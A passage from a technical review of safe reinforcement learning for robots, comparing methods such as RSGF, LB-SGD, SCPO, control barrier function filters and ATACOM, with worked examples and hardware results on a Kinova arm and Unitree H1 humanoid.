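rollouts, where B limits the size of each gradient entry estimated from one rollout, and δ is the probability that the estimates for one update miss their tolerance. With B = 1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.001, a controller with two gains needs about 3,600 rollouts per update. A network with 100,000 weights needs about 400 million. At 20 seconds per rollout, one update would take 20 hours for the two gains and about 250 years for the network.

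The failure probabilities of the updates add up, so with a δ of 0.001, the bound on the total failure probability reaches 1 after 1,000 updates and guarantees nothing. Lowering δ to 0.00001 fixes this and raises the requirement for two gains only to about 5,400 rollouts. Greater precision requires a larger increase, because halving the tolerance quadruples the number of rollouts.

The requirement grows with n because the proof bounds the error of every gradient entry separately. *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes* (Ni and Kamgarpour, 2023) avoids this factor by bounding the length of the whole error vector. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99, the length of ∇ log π(a | s) never exceeds 1, and the cost is scaled so that a rollout's total can't exceed 1. The bound then gives about 570,000 rollouts for the same tolerance and failure probability, regardless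 of the number of weights. Collecting them would still take more than four months of continuous operation for a single update, and the length of ∇ log π(a | s) may increase with the size of the network.

A policy at the earlier limit of one broken gear per 100 rollouts would break about 36 gears in the 3,600 rollouts of a single update. A tolerance of 0.1 would be ten times that limit, so the estimates couldn't show whether the policy met the limit. SafeOpt, by comparison, tuned a drone's two gains in 30 evaluations, though without a valid guarantee.

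### Training a humanoid and a drone

An earlier version of RSGF required unbiased estimates and had run only in fairly simple simulations. Mestres and colleagues extended the theory to biased estimates and combined the method with PPO. In each round, PPO makes its usual 20 small updates, and the program treats their total as the desired step. The program keeps this step if it satisfies the RSGF condition and otherwise computes the nearest step that does.

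The table gives the safety limits and the amount of simulated training for each policy. Three policies control the G1, a humanoid robot, and one controls the Crazyflie, a small drone. The "base" is the central part of the humanoid's body.

| Task | Safety limits | Simulated time steps |
|---|---|---|
| Walking | Base at least 0.67 m high, roll within 0.35 radians, pitch within 0.5 radians, centre of pressure within the area supported by the feet | 520 million |
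| Squatting | Base at least 0.4 m high | 590 million |
| Crawling | Base and head at most 0.2 m high | 790 million |
| Drone flight | At least 0.1 m from obstacles and the edge of the arena | 790 million |

In the walking task, RSGF broke the limits far less often than ordinary PPO and eventually earned a similar reward. In the squatting and crawling tasks, it learned the movements within the height limits, while PPO did not. For squatting, CPO and PPO-Lag were both less safe than RSGF. CPO also performed worse, while PPO-Lag performed about as well.

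PPO with a penalty for unsafe behaviour matched RSGF in both respects when the penalty had the right weight. RSGF's advantage on this task is therefore that it does not require tuning that weight. According to the paper, the right weight varies greatly from task to task.

The drone had to reach a hover target that changed every five seconds while some of the obstacles flew towards it. RSGF kept the violation rate low throughout training and achieved nearly as high a return as PPO. PPO got its higher return by flying less safely, even though its reward penalized dangerous flight. Larger penalties made PPO's training unstable, although Mestres and colleagues concede that more careful tuning might have helped.

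All of this training took place in simulation. For squatting alone, 590 million steps at 50 steps a second would take more than four months of continuous movement on one robot. Only the finished policies ran on the real G1 and Crazyflie, without further training. The drone dodged two approaching obstacles and stayed inside the arena. The paper gives no violation counts for the hardware and shows simulated violation rates only as curves. The results are good evidence that policies trained this way can work on real robots, but they don't show whether training on the robots themselves would be safe.

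### How far the experiments are from the theorem

Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments did not meet the rollout bound or the step-size condition. They also say that the guarantees are loose compared with the safety they measured and that they have no tight figures for the biases. In the crawling task, they gradually lowered the height limit from 0.3 to 0.2 metres during training, but the theorem covers only updates made under the same limit.

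In the published settings, the squatting network has more than 160,000 weights, so with the unit constants used above, the theorem would require over 600 million complete rollouts per update. Each update used only 4,096 fragments, each lasting 24 steps, or about half a second.

α was 0.00002, which makes the last term of c̄ so large that c̄ would be over 250 even with no bias and a tolerance of 0.1. The discounted cost in these experiments can't exceed 100. The theorem also guarantees very little recovery from an initial violation, which an untrained humanoid will probably have. Over the roughly 6,000 updates of the squatting run, the guaranteed reduction is only about 6%.

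Discounting also weakens the guarantee for the humanoid. Its cost limit was meant to keep the probability of any violation in a ten-second episode at 10% or less. The limit would do this without discounting, but the experiments used a discount factor of 0.99 over 500 steps. With these values, the paper's formula gives an upper bound of about 3 on that probability, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. The theorem therefore doesn't explain the low violation rates observed in training.

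### Log barriers

The infinite cost of unstable gains acted as a barrier in the linear-quadratic problem. An engineer can build a similar barrier at any cost limit by adding a logarithm to the objective. Usmanova, As and colleagues (2022), in *Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, develop a method of this kind, called LB-SGD. For one constraint, it maximises

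J(θ) + η log(−V(θ))

The logarithm falls without bound as V approaches zero from below. Its gradient pushes the policy away from the limit with a strength of η divided by the remaining margin. In the one-parameter example, if the return also rises by 1 per unit, the two gradients cancel when the margin equals η. With η = 0.01, the search stops 0.01 short of the limit, so a smaller η allows a better final policy.

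To keep a long step from jumping over the barrier, LB-SGD limits the length of each step to

m / (2s + √(mL))

where m is the current margin, s is the slope of the cost along the step and L again limits how fast that slope can change. A step of this length uses at most half the margin. With m = 0.2 and s and L both 1, the limit is 0.082. To allow for noise, the program uses a cautious estimate of the margin and of the slope. Usmanova and colleagues prove that all the policies are then feasible with high probability, provided that the first one is safe and the limits on L and the noise are correct.

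Getting close to the best policy requires the further assumption that, near the edge of the feasible set, some direction always leads away from all the nearby limits at once. Otherwise the search can get so close to the edge that the safe step size becomes practically zero.

The method is very sensitive to noise near the limit because it divides by the estimated margin. If the true margin is 0.2 and the estimate is 0.01 too low, the barrier's push is 5% too strong. At a true margin of 0.02, the same error doubles the push. In the analysis by Ni and Kamgarpour, who apply LB-SGD to CMDPs, the number of rollouts needed for an accurate gradient is inversely proportional to the fourth power of the margin, so halving the margin requires 16 times as many rollouts.

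The total number of samples over the whole search rises even faster with the desired accuracy. Halving the allowed gap to the best return takes about 64 times as many samples. Ni and Kamgarpour cite a method that takes only 16 times as many, but its constraint violations only average out to zero over training. They see the difference as a consequence of exploring safely and leave open whether a better algorithm could reduce it.

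The experiment tested LB-SGD on a 6 × 6 grid, where the program moved one cell at a time towards a goal, with a 10% chance of going in the wrong direction. Two constraints limited the time spent in two forbidden strips. Even on this small grid, each update used 3,000 rollouts. After 4,000 updates, or about 12 million rollouts, LB-SGD was within about 0.02 of a limit, while a rival method that adjusts a multiplier was still about 0.5 away. Another log-barrier method with a fixed step size learned faster than LB-SGD and came closer to the best reward, but only after someone tuned the step size by hand to avoid violations.

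All three methods stayed feasible in the published comparison, but Ni and Kamgarpour warn that estimation errors can occasionally make any of them produce an infeasible policy. If that happens, they suggest returning to an earlier policy, collecting more rollouts and taking a smaller step. On a robot, restoring the earlier policy's weights does not repair a gear that the infeasible policy broke.

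### A backup controller and a network that starts at zero

An engineer often has a controller that is safe but slow. Cao, Borrelli and Joa (2025), in *Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection*, use it as the starting point for learning. In their method, SCPO, the command is

u = π_safe(s) + φ_θ(s)

where π_safe is the backup controller and φ_θ is a neural network. The last layer of the network starts with all its weights at zero, so the first policy is exactly the backup controller. Very close to the target, the program switches the network off. To ensure stability, SCPO also requires a Lyapunov function for the backup controller, and every later policy must make this function fall at each step, though possibly more slowly.

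To measure safety, the program runs a policy in a chosen set of critical situations and records one number for each limit, negative if the policy is safe. It stores recent trial updates with their safety results and searches for the mixture of them that is closest to the desired step and still safe, so it doesn't need the gradients of the safety numbers. With ten stored updates, it solves for only ten numbers, even if the network has a million weights. This search is a small quadratic program with quadratic constraints.

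With one stored update of length 1, the program only has to choose the share ξ of it to take. Suppose the current policy has a safety value of −0.2 and the full update has 0.8. If the slope of the safety value changes by at most 1 per unit of movement, the condition is

−0.2(1 − ξ) + 0.8ξ + ½(ξ² + |ξ|) ≤ 0

The first two terms form a straight line between the two measurements. The last term allows for curvature, which can affect both the new policy and the slope inferred from the trial. The program may take about 13% of the update.

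Safety then follows by induction. The first policy is safe because it is the backup controller. Whenever the current policy is safe, making no change satisfies the condition, so the quadratic program always has a solution. If the allowance for curvature is large enough, that solution is another safe policy, and the same argument applies to the next update. Nobody knows the right allowance for a neural network, so the algorithm estimates it from the stored updates. It then tests the new policy and, if the policy is unsafe, increases the allowance and tries again.

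This argument covers the policies that the algorithm accepts, but not the ones it tries out. Before each projection, the algorithm runs the policy from the full, unprojected update to measure its safety. In the example, that policy has a safety value of 0.8, which breaks the limit. On a robot, the arm could hit its stop during this safety measurement. The later test of the projected policy carries the same risk if the allowance for curvature is still too small.

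Such trials do no harm in simulation. On hardware, the program could shrink each trial update until the update was certain to be safe, but that would require a slope limit like LoSBO's, which is just as hard to find here.

Both of Cao and colleagues' experiments were small computer studies. In the first, a network had to imitate a curve made of three sine waves while keeping its output between −1.4 and 1.4, although parts of the curve lay outside this range. With SCPO, the output followed the curve within the limits and levelled off at them elsewhere. A network trained with a penalty instead of a projection exceeded the limits. Cao and colleagues note that this comparison is not entirely fair, since the penalty method received gradients of the constraint and SCPO did not.

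In the second, the program controlled a simulated frictionless mass with a new command every 0.1 seconds, much like the two-gain joint. It learned by imitating a deliberately bad expert whose commands were aggressive and noisy. The learned policy moved towards the expert's behaviour but could still bring the mass to its target from everywhere the backup controller could. The expert failed from a substantial part of that region.

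These results show that the projection can reject harmful updates, but the program in the first study checked the output limits at only 64 points. On a robot, it would check only the situations someone thought to include. The theory also assumes that the same command in the same state always has the same effect, which is not true of a robot with sensor noise and worn gears.

### Starting points, data and caution

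SCPO has the strictest starting requirement because it needs a backup controller that has already been proved stable. LB-SGD needs an initial policy that is feasible with some margin. RSGF can start from an infeasible policy and move toward a feasible one, but a physical robot would have to run unsafe policies until it reached one.

RSGF and LB-SGD collect all their data with the current policy, so they never need to run an unsafe one on purpose. But they must estimate the gradient of the cost, which takes a very large number of rollouts. SCPO needs only a few runs in each test situation, provided the robot behaves repeatably, but some of those runs may use unsafe policies.

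Even with perfect measurements, some methods take more cautious steps than others. The table gives the length of each method's next step in the one-parameter example, where the return and the cost both rise by 1 per unit of the parameter. RSGF uses a step size of 0.5, and LB-SGD uses η = 0.01.

| Margin below the limit | RSGF | SCPO | LB-SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| 0.2 | 0.092 | 0.128 | 0.082 |
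| 0.02 | 0.0099 | 0.0133 | 0.0024 |

SCPO takes the longest steps here because it is allowed to use up the whole margin in one step, whereas the other two always leave at least half of it. With many parameters, however, SCPO can be the most restrictive of the three. Unlike RSGF, which can turn in any direction, it can only combine directions it has already tried, so learning stalls if all of them lead out of the safe region. Cao and colleagues name this as the method's main limitation.

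LB-SGD slows sharply near the limit because the barrier is steepest there, and it needs the most rollouts there. RSGF has a rollout bound that doesn't depend on the margin, but its guarantee is weaker because it allows violations up to c̄ unless the engineer tightens the limit first.

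## Correcting unsafe actions before they reach the robot

With the methods so far, the program has to judge a whole policy before the robot runs it, which takes either a known safe set of parameters or a very large number of rollouts. A safety filter checks each command instead. At every time step the policy proposes an action, an optimiser finds the nearest action that meets the constraints, and the robot executes that one:

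minimise ‖a − a_req‖² subject to a ∈ S(s)

Here a_req is the requested action and S(s) is the set of safe actions in state s. If a_req is already in S(s), it passes unchanged. The problem has only as many unknowns as the robot has motor commands, even if the policy is a network with a million weights.

The difficult part is S(s), because an action can be harmless now and still make a later violation unavoidable. The elbow in the first section was within its limit at 1.1 radians but was moving too fast to stop in time. S(s) must therefore contain only actions after which the robot can stay safe, and working this out takes some kind of model. (The figures in the joint, elbow and hand examples are again the author's own.)

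### A joint that slows down near its limit

Suppose a joint moves at whatever velocity u the program commands, and its position x must stay below 1. The margin is h = 1 − x. A control barrier function is a function of the state that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge, like this margin. The filter limits how fast the function may fall. If the margin may shrink at a rate of at most twice its current size, the condition is

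u ≤ 2(1 − x)

At x = 0.8, a requested velocity of 1.0 becomes 0.4, while requests of 0.3 or −1.0 pass unchanged. If the policy keeps requesting 1.0, the velocity falls to 0.2 at x = 0.9 and to 0.02 at x = 0.99, so the joint approaches the limit without reaching it. The correction also works when commands are sent at intervals, if the intervals are short. With a new command every 0.1 seconds, the distance to the limit shrinks by at most a fifth per step. With 0.6 seconds between commands, the joint would travel from 0.8 to 1.04, past the limit, before the next correction.

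The engineer chooses the factor 2. With a factor of 10, a request of 1.0 would pass until x = 0.9, but the joint would then brake five times as hard.

Real motors produce torque, which changes the velocity first and the position only later, so the condition has to limit acceleration. Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement*, use

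acceleration ≤ −λv + (λ²/4ζ²)(x_max − x)

where v is the velocity, λ sets how quickly the joint may approach its limit, and ζ, which is at least 1, adds damping. Take the elbow with its limit of 1.2 radians, moving outward at 3 radians per second, and set λ = 20 and ζ = 1. The filter starts braking at 0.6 radians and never needs more than 11 radians per second squared. If someone switched it on only when the elbow had reached 1.1 radians, it would call for 50, but the elbow can brake at 30 at most. No command would then satisfy both the barrier condition and the torque limit, and the optimisation problem would be infeasible.

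### The model behind each filter

A barrier condition on acceleration needs the robot's equations of motion. An engineer may not have them but may have plenty of recorded movements. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, train a small model on such records. It predicts a safety signal c̄, which is any measured quantity that must stay below a limit C, one time step ahead:

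c̄(next state) ≈ c̄(s) + g(s)ᵀa

A neural network computes g(s), so the prediction can depend on the state in a complicated way. But it is linear in the action, which gives the nearest safe action a simple formula:

a_safe = a − λg(s), with λ = max(0, (c̄(s) + g(s)ᵀa − C) / (g(s)ᵀg(s)))

Suppose a robot's hand is at a height of 0.95 metres and must not rise above 1 metre. Two joints raise it, with g = (0.1, 0.05), and the policy outputs the action (1, 1). The predicted height is 1.10 metres, so λ is 8 and the corrected action is (0.2, 0.6), which brings the hand to exactly 1 metre. The correction slows the first joint more because that joint affects the height more.

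This linear safety layer takes only a few lines of code, but the formula assumes that at most one limit is active at a time. In a corner, the correction for one wall can push the robot into the other. Dalal and colleagues suggest using only the distance to the nearer wall, or trying every combination of limits if there are few. The layer also predicts only one step ahead, so they place the limit slightly inside the true one to leave room for inertia.

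Dalal and colleagues report that the layer prevented all constraint violations during training in simulation and sped up learning. But the layer first needed data from 1,000 episodes of random actions per task, each of which ended early if it violated a constraint. A robot without existing records could therefore be damaged while collecting this data, before the violation-free training began. Dalal and colleagues compare ending an episode early to industrial systems in which a conservative controller takes over when a warning appears, but a robot would need to have such a controller already.

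*GUARD* (2023), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, describes a variant called the unrolling safety layer. It learns to predict each action's long-term cost and adjusts the proposed action by gradient steps until the predicted cost is acceptable. Dalal and colleagues had tried gradient steps on a network that took both state and action as inputs. The corrections worked but needed much more computation and careful tuning, and they could end in a local minimum.

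A predictive filter simulates the robot's movement after the requested action and allows the action only if some plan would still keep the robot within its limits. The elbow filter in the first section, which started braking at 1.05 radians, works this way. At the same speed, the barrier filter would have to start braking at about 0.98 radians even with λ = 54, roughly the highest value the elbow's brakes can support. The predictive filter therefore leaves the policy more freedom, but it needs a model that stays accurate over the whole plan and must find a plan in every control cycle.

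*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* (Gros, Zanon and Bemporad, 2020) describes a robust version for uncertain models. For each future step, the model gives a region that contains every state the real robot could reach, and the plan must be safe throughout that region. The paper's only test was a small simulation of a point that had to stay inside a circle despite random disturbances.

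*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) also describes reachability filters, which use the largest set of states from which the robot can avoid failure forever. The table compares the four kinds of filter.

| Filter | Condition for passing a request | Model it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Linear safety layer | Predicted signal stays below its limit after one step | Learned one-step model, linear in the action |
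| Control barrier function | Margin shrinks no faster than a set rate | Equations of motion and a suitable barrier function |
| Predictive filter | A safe plan still exists after the action | Model that is accurate over several steps, with error bounds |
| Reachability filter | Next state lies in the largest controllable safe set | Dynamics and a solution, often approximate, over the whole state space |

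### Why a filter can disrupt learning

At x = 0.8, the filter changes requests of 0.5, 1.0 and 3.0 to 0.4, so a small change in any of them has no effect on the robot. If the program computes the policy gradient through the filter, the contribution from this state is correctly zero, but it doesn't show which request would have been better. A policy whose requests are nearly all unsafe can therefore stop learning.

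Ignoring the filter causes a different problem. Suppose a simple policy requests the same speed θ everywhere. The joint spends half its time in open space, where the reward for moving at speed u is −(u − 0.6)², and half near its limit at x = 0.8, where the reward is u. The best θ is 0.6, because the filter holds the speed at 0.4 near the limit. A program that ignores the filter keeps increasing θ beyond 0.6, because moving faster near the limit would raise the reward, even though the robot's speed there doesn't change. It settles at 1.1. The filter still prevents any violation, but the policy performs worse because the joint moves almost twice as fast as it should in open space.

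Gros and colleagues derive a correction for deterministic policies, which always request the same action in the same state. These policies usually learn from the slope of the advantage A(s, a), which measures how much better an action is than the policy's usual behaviour. The corrected gradient is

∇J(θ) = E[ ∇π(s) · M(s) · ∇ₐA(s, a) ]

evaluated at the action the robot executed. If no constraint is active, M is the identity matrix and changes nothing. If linear constraints are active, M = NNᵀ, where the columns of N are perpendicular unit vectors that point along the constraints. Curved constraints require an additional term. M removes the part of the gradient that the filter would cancel. In the speed example, M is zero near the limit, so the search settles at the correct value of 0.6.

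For the hand at its height limit, M has the rows (0.2, −0.4) and (−0.4, 0.8). If the advantage rises equally with both joint speeds, its slope is (1, 1) and the corrected slope is (−0.2, 0.4). The program learns to move the second joint faster and the first one slower, which keeps the hand at the same height.

A policy with exploration noise needs a different correction. If 90% of the actions requested at x = 0.8 exceed 0.4, the robot executes exactly 0.4 in 90% of the steps at that position. The executed actions then have no ordinary probability density, so the likelihood-ratio formula no longer applies. Gros and colleagues show that the program should use the probability of the requested action but the advantage of the executed one. This gives an unbiased gradient of the return with the filter in place, though not of the return that the requested actions would have produced without it.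 *FAITH* (2026), a method for robots with many joints, applies the same rule in PPO, using the probabilities of the requested actions and the returns of the filtered rollouts.

Neither correction makes requests of 1.0 and 3.0 distinguishable. With noise, the average gradient from a fully filtered state is still zero, and all that remains is random variation. Liao, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Constraint-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning Based on Dynamic Decoupled Spherical Radial Squashing*, therefore replace the filter with a smooth map. It limits how far each joint's position command may change in one step:

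new command = previous command + R · z/√(1 + z²)

The network's output z can be any number. R is the smaller of the joint's rate limit and the distance to its position limit. A larger z always produces a slightly larger change, so the gradient never reaches zero. But at z = 3 the slope is only 3% of its value near z = 0, so the method penalizes large outputs to keep z in the useful range.

In simulations of four robots, each trained with two learning algorithms, the smooth map achieved between 1.08 and almost 4 times the return of a correction that replaced the policy's unsafe actions with the nearest safe ones. But the value function learned with that correction didn't account for it, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of smoothness. The map also handles only separate limits for each joint, which would not stop a robot's hand from hitting its own body.

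### Building the constraint into the action space

*Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold* (Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues, 2024) extends this idea to more complicated limits. Its method, ATACOM (acting on the tangent space of the constraint manifold), gives the policy a new set of actions, all of which are safe if the model is correct.

For each limit k(s) ≤ 0, the method adds a slack variable μ, which equals the remaining margin, so that k(s) + μ = 0. For the joint, μ = 1 − x, and the possible pairs (x, μ) form a straight line, which is the constraint manifold. With many joints and curved limits, the manifold is a curved surface. At every point, the program computes the directions that run along the surface, and the policy sets how far to move in each.

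For the joint, with a slack rate of 2μ, the policy's output z produces the velocity

u = 2μz/√(1 + 4μ²)

At x = 0.8, an output of 1 gives a velocity of 0.37, and an output of 0.5 gives 0.19. The velocity falls to zero as the margin shrinks to zero, for any finite z. Unlike the barrier filter, the method gives different velocities for different outputs, so the gradient vanishes only at the limit.

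The full command has two more terms. One cancels any natural movement of the robot that would carry it past a limit, and the other pulls the robot back if it has left the surface. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Dynamic High-Dimensional Robotic Tasks* (2022), which presents an earlier version, notes that the second term is necessary when the command is applied in discrete time steps, because a short straight step along a curved surface ends slightly off it.

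ATACOM needs a model of the dynamics in which the command enters linearly, and smooth formulas for all the constraints. The robot must also have enough freedom of movement to satisfy every active limit at once. The method doesn't need a backup controller, a safe initial policy or an optimiser in the control loop. Liu and colleagues prove that violations stay bounded if disturbances are bounded, but not that violations never occur.

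They tested the method on an air hockey robot that has to strike the puck into the opponent's goal. Earlier work on ATACOM had only run finished policies on real robots, but this robot continued to improve its policy during operation. This makes it a stronger test than the humanoid training in the previous section, where the robot learned entirely in simulation. However, the air hockey robot was only fine-tuning its policy, so the test doesn't show that a robot could safely learn the game from scratch.

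The method also slows movements away from a limit. At x = 0.8, an output of −1 moves the joint back at only 0.37, although moving back at full speed would be safe. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Magliano, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that this hampers exploration, especially early in training. Its version ignores any limit that an action would move the robot away from, so an output of −1 gives a velocity of almost −1. The paper reports much faster learning in simulation and, on some tasks, better final performance.

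### Staying close to a policy that already works

All these methods need a model of the robot or of its safety signals. Cloete, Vertovec and Abate (2025), in *SPoRt*, instead use a base policy whose failure rate is already known from rollouts. At every step, they limit how much more likely the new policy may make any action:

π_new(a | s) / π_base(a | s) ≤ α

Each step can make a dangerous sequence of actions at most α times as likely as under the base policy, so a rollout of T steps can make it at most αᵀ times as likely. If the base policy fails in a share ε of rollouts, the new policy therefore fails in a share of at most εαᵀ. The proof doesn't need a model of the robot's physics, but it assumes that the robot and its starting conditions stay the same.

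In every state, the program projects the new policy's action probabilities onto those that satisfy the ratio constraint. For Gaussian policies, this takes milliseconds. The projected policy must have less exploration noise than the base policy, because a Gaussian with thicker tails would make some extreme actions more than α times as likely.

Cloete and colleagues tested the method on a simulated vehicle that had to reach a goal without entering a hazard. Using about 10,000 rollouts, they bounded the base policy's failure rate at 0.9%. With α = 1.12 and at most 21 steps, the bound for the new policy was about 10%, and the policy reached the goal 2.1% sooner. At α = 1.25, the bound reached 100% and so guaranteed nothing, although a separate estimate from test rollouts gave a failure rate of at most about 2.5%.

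The bound gets much worse with longer rollouts. In a 500-step rollout, limiting the increase in the failure bound to tenfold would cap the ratio at 1.0046, so the new policy could barely differ from the old one. Cloete and colleagues had already reduced the control frequency tenfold to keep T small, which would be hard on a robot that has to catch its balance.

### Tests on a Kinova arm and a Unitree H1

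Muraccioli and colleagues tested their acceleration filter on two real robots in a July 2026 study. The filter enforces limits on joint position, velocity and torque, and prevents the robot's parts from colliding with each other. To compensate for errors in the model, it estimates unexpected forces from the robot's movement.

The first robot was a Kinova Gen3, an arm with seven joints, whose reaching policy was trained without safety constraints. In normal use, the arm alternated between two targets 200 millimetres apart, and the filter changed its path by less than half a millimetre, if at all. The researchers then changed the policy's reference pose, which led it to command an unsafe position. Without the filter, a joint passed its limit and the arm shut itself down, but the filter kept the joint within its limit.

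The second robot was a Unitree H1, a humanoid with 19 joints. Its walking policy was trained with a method that randomly ends rollouts when a constraint is violated. The constraints covered joint position, torque and ankle collisions, but not joint velocity. The table gives violations per second on the real robot. One version of the filter finds the nearest torque, and the other finds the torque that produces the nearest acceleration.

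| Limit | No filter | Nearest torque | Nearest acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint position | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Joint velocity | 1.05 | 0.80 | 1.32 |
| Self-collision | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Torque | 8.97 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10.04 | 0.80 | 1.32 |

The nearest-torque filter reduced violations by 92%, but almost all of the reduction came from the torque limit, which a simple cap on torque would also have enforced. Velocity violations fell by only 24% with this filter and rose by 26% with the other version. In simulation both versions eliminated all violations, so the violations that remained on the real robot probably came from errors in the model and in the force estimates. The real H1 weighed over 8 kilograms more than its official model. The researchers corrected the model by hand, but the force estimate still lagged when a foot hit the ground.

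The theory predicts such violations. If unmodelled forces change a joint's acceleration by at most δ, a joint that starts within its velocity limit can exceed it by up to δ/λ. With λ = 10, an acceleration error of 5 radians per second squared lets the joint exceed its limit by up to 0.5 radians per second. This bound does not apply if the optimisation problem is infeasible.

The paper also claims to reduce hardware-damaging failures, but it doesn't report how many parts broke. Besides the shutdown of the arm and the violation rates, the evidence consists of simulated walks that ended when the robot fell, violated a limit or reached one minute. Under an aggressive speed command, every H1 walk without the filter ended with a violation, at a median of 2.6 seconds. With the filter, every walk ended in a fall, at a median of about 3 seconds. An unfiltered robot that was allowed to continue after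 violations lasted about as long as the filtered one. The filter kept the joints within their limits but didn't prevent falls, which can also damage a humanoid.

On uneven ground, the robot lasted about 10 to 11 seconds with or without the filter. The optimisation problem had no solution in about 5% of cases for the nearest-torque version and 11% for the other. When that happened, the program either damped the joints or temporarily returned to the original policy with a torque cap, and neither choice clearly affected how long the robot lasted. The filter therefore caused no measurable loss of performance in these tests, but the H1 tests measured only survival time, not how well the robot followed its commands.

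### Filtering during training or only afterwards

Muraccioli and colleagues apply their filter only to trained policies. They argue that strict constraints during training can limit exploration and slow learning. A filter added afterwards works with any policy, and an engineer can change its limits without retraining, for example when a camera detects a new obstacle. The Kinova results support this approach for policies that rarely output unsafe actions.

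The usual objection to adding a filter only after training is that the policy hasn't been trained to work with it. Oh and colleagues cite earlier studies in which such policies kept outputting unsafe commands, so the robot alternated between the policy's commands and the filter's corrections.

Oh and colleagues also prove that filtering during training need not reduce the best achievable return. Their theorem assumes a perfect filter, which passes every action that leaves the robot able to stay safe and replaces every other action with a safe one. Such a filter never changes the actions of the best safe policy, so that policy earns the same return with or without it. No filtered policy can do better, because every action the robot executes is safe. A learning algorithm that treats the filter as part of the environment therefore has the same optimum as one that searches only among safe policies.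 In their simulations, filtered training produced no violations, and the final return matched or exceeded that of unfiltered policies.

Real filters are rarely perfect, and they can block safe actions. At x = 0.8, the barrier condition blocks a request of 1.0, although a joint that gets a new command every 0.1 seconds would reach only 0.9 and could still stop. If the best policy needs that speed, training with the filter can't find that policy. Learned filters can also pass unsafe actions. *FAITH* notes that its filter only approximates the perfect one, so the theory doesn't guarantee that the deployed controller is safe.

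The vehicle study by Cloete and colleagues directly compares the two approaches, although its projection limits action probabilities instead of checking for danger. One policy learned to drive fast without the projection, which was added after training, and the other learned with it in place. With a loose ratio of α = 100, the first policy's average path crossed the hazard, while the second policy stayed outside it and had an estimated failure rate of no more than about 2.5%. The second policy took an average of 12.0 steps to reach the goal, compared with 11.3 for the first and 14.0 for the base policy.

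A robot that learns on its own hardware needs the filter during training, because exploration produces unsafe actions. A policy that learns in simulation can train without the filter if it will rarely need correction on the robot. If corrections will be frequent, training with the same filter is probably better. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) trains robot policies this way in a "touchdown" game and finds that they learn to avoid actions the filter would override.

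However, a policy that trains with a filter may come to depend on it. Near its limit, the joint moves at 0.4 whether the policy outputs 0.5 or 3.0, so training does not push the policy to slow down by itself. If an engineer later removes or loosens the filter, the robot may execute commands it has never carried out before.

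## Training in simulation or on the robot

An engineer can avoid dangerous exploration on the hardware by training the policy in simulation and copying only the finished network to the robot. Training then requires neither a safe starting controller nor a safety filter. Legged robots are usually trained this way. Lee, Schroth and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Constrained Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Legged Locomotion*, call training on hardware "both impractical and hazardous", because the standard algorithms explore at random and need a lot of data.

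Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, trained walking controllers for 1.6 billion time steps. At their rate of 100 commands a second, one physical robot would have to walk for half a year without a break. In simulation, the main training took about a day on a single computer. (The calculations in this section's examples are again the author's own.)

### Errors that appear only on the machine

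A policy that meets its constraints in simulation may violate them on the real robot, which may be heavier or slower to respond than the simulated one. Nobody finds out until the robot runs the policy, so simulation moves the risk from training to deployment. This is a large gain, because the robot runs one finished policy instead of thousands of unfinished ones. But a finished policy also moves the robot faster than an untrained one does, and the robot may be working where nobody is standing by with an emergency stop.

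Delay can make stable gains unstable. The two-gain joint is stable at (100, 12) if each new torque acts immediately. If the torque arrives 0.04 seconds late, which is less than half a control step, oscillations grow by about 3% per step. With a full step of delay, they grow by 57% per step. Training without the delay would not expose this instability, so the program could select these gains.

Friction limits how hard a leg can push sideways before its foot slips. A foot that pushes sideways with half its downward force holds on a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.8 but slips when the coefficient is about 0.25, and the leg may then swing into its stop. *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* used a surface with this lower coefficient in its tests, a whiteboard smeared with machine lubricant.

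Errors in the simulator's contact model make the simulated load on the gears differ from the real load. If the floor behaves like a spring, the peak force of a footstep grows with the square root of the floor's stiffness. A step that peaks at 30 newtons in simulation would peak at 60 on a real floor four times as stiff as the simulated one.

Short simulated episodes can easily miss overheating. In *CaT*, Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024) trained a small four-legged robot in ten-second episodes, so a policy that overheats a knee motor after five minutes could complete every episode without overheating it. A torque limit wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because a motor can overheat while holding a steady torque below the limit. Kim and colleagues penalize squared torque in their reward, which discourages heating, but none of their constraints limits temperature.

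Simulators may also leave out wear. Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2019) warn in *Value constrained model-free continuous control* that training only for reward often produces abrupt commands that cause wear.

The usual remedy for modelling errors is domain randomisation, which varies the simulated physics so that the policy has to work for many slightly different robots. Kim and colleagues vary sensor noise, motor friction, PD gains, foot positions and shapes, ground friction and control delay. This resembles tightening the joint's stability condition to cover a range of inertias, and it has a similar drawback: a policy that must suit a wide range of robots tends to be cautious. Domain randomisation also covers only the errors that the engineer thought to include.

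The H1 humanoid from the previous section shows how large the remaining gap can be. Its unfiltered walking policy was trained with a torque constraint, but Muraccioli and colleagues report that it still exceeded the torque limits 3.14 times a second in simulation and almost three times as often on the real robot.

### Limits and violations on legged robots

Constraints in simulated training only have to shape the policy that the robot will eventually run. Unlike those in the earlier sections, they don't have to protect the robot during learning.

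Kim and colleagues used three reward terms and eleven constraints. Six constraints limit how often something undesirable happens, such as a joint leaving its range or a body part other than a foot touching the ground. The other five limit averages, such as the speed at which a foot slides on the ground.

Their algorithm uses a logarithmic barrier, which requires a feasible policy from the start, and a random network is rarely feasible. The program therefore replaces each limit d with a temporary one:

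temporary limit = max(d, current cost + 0.02d)

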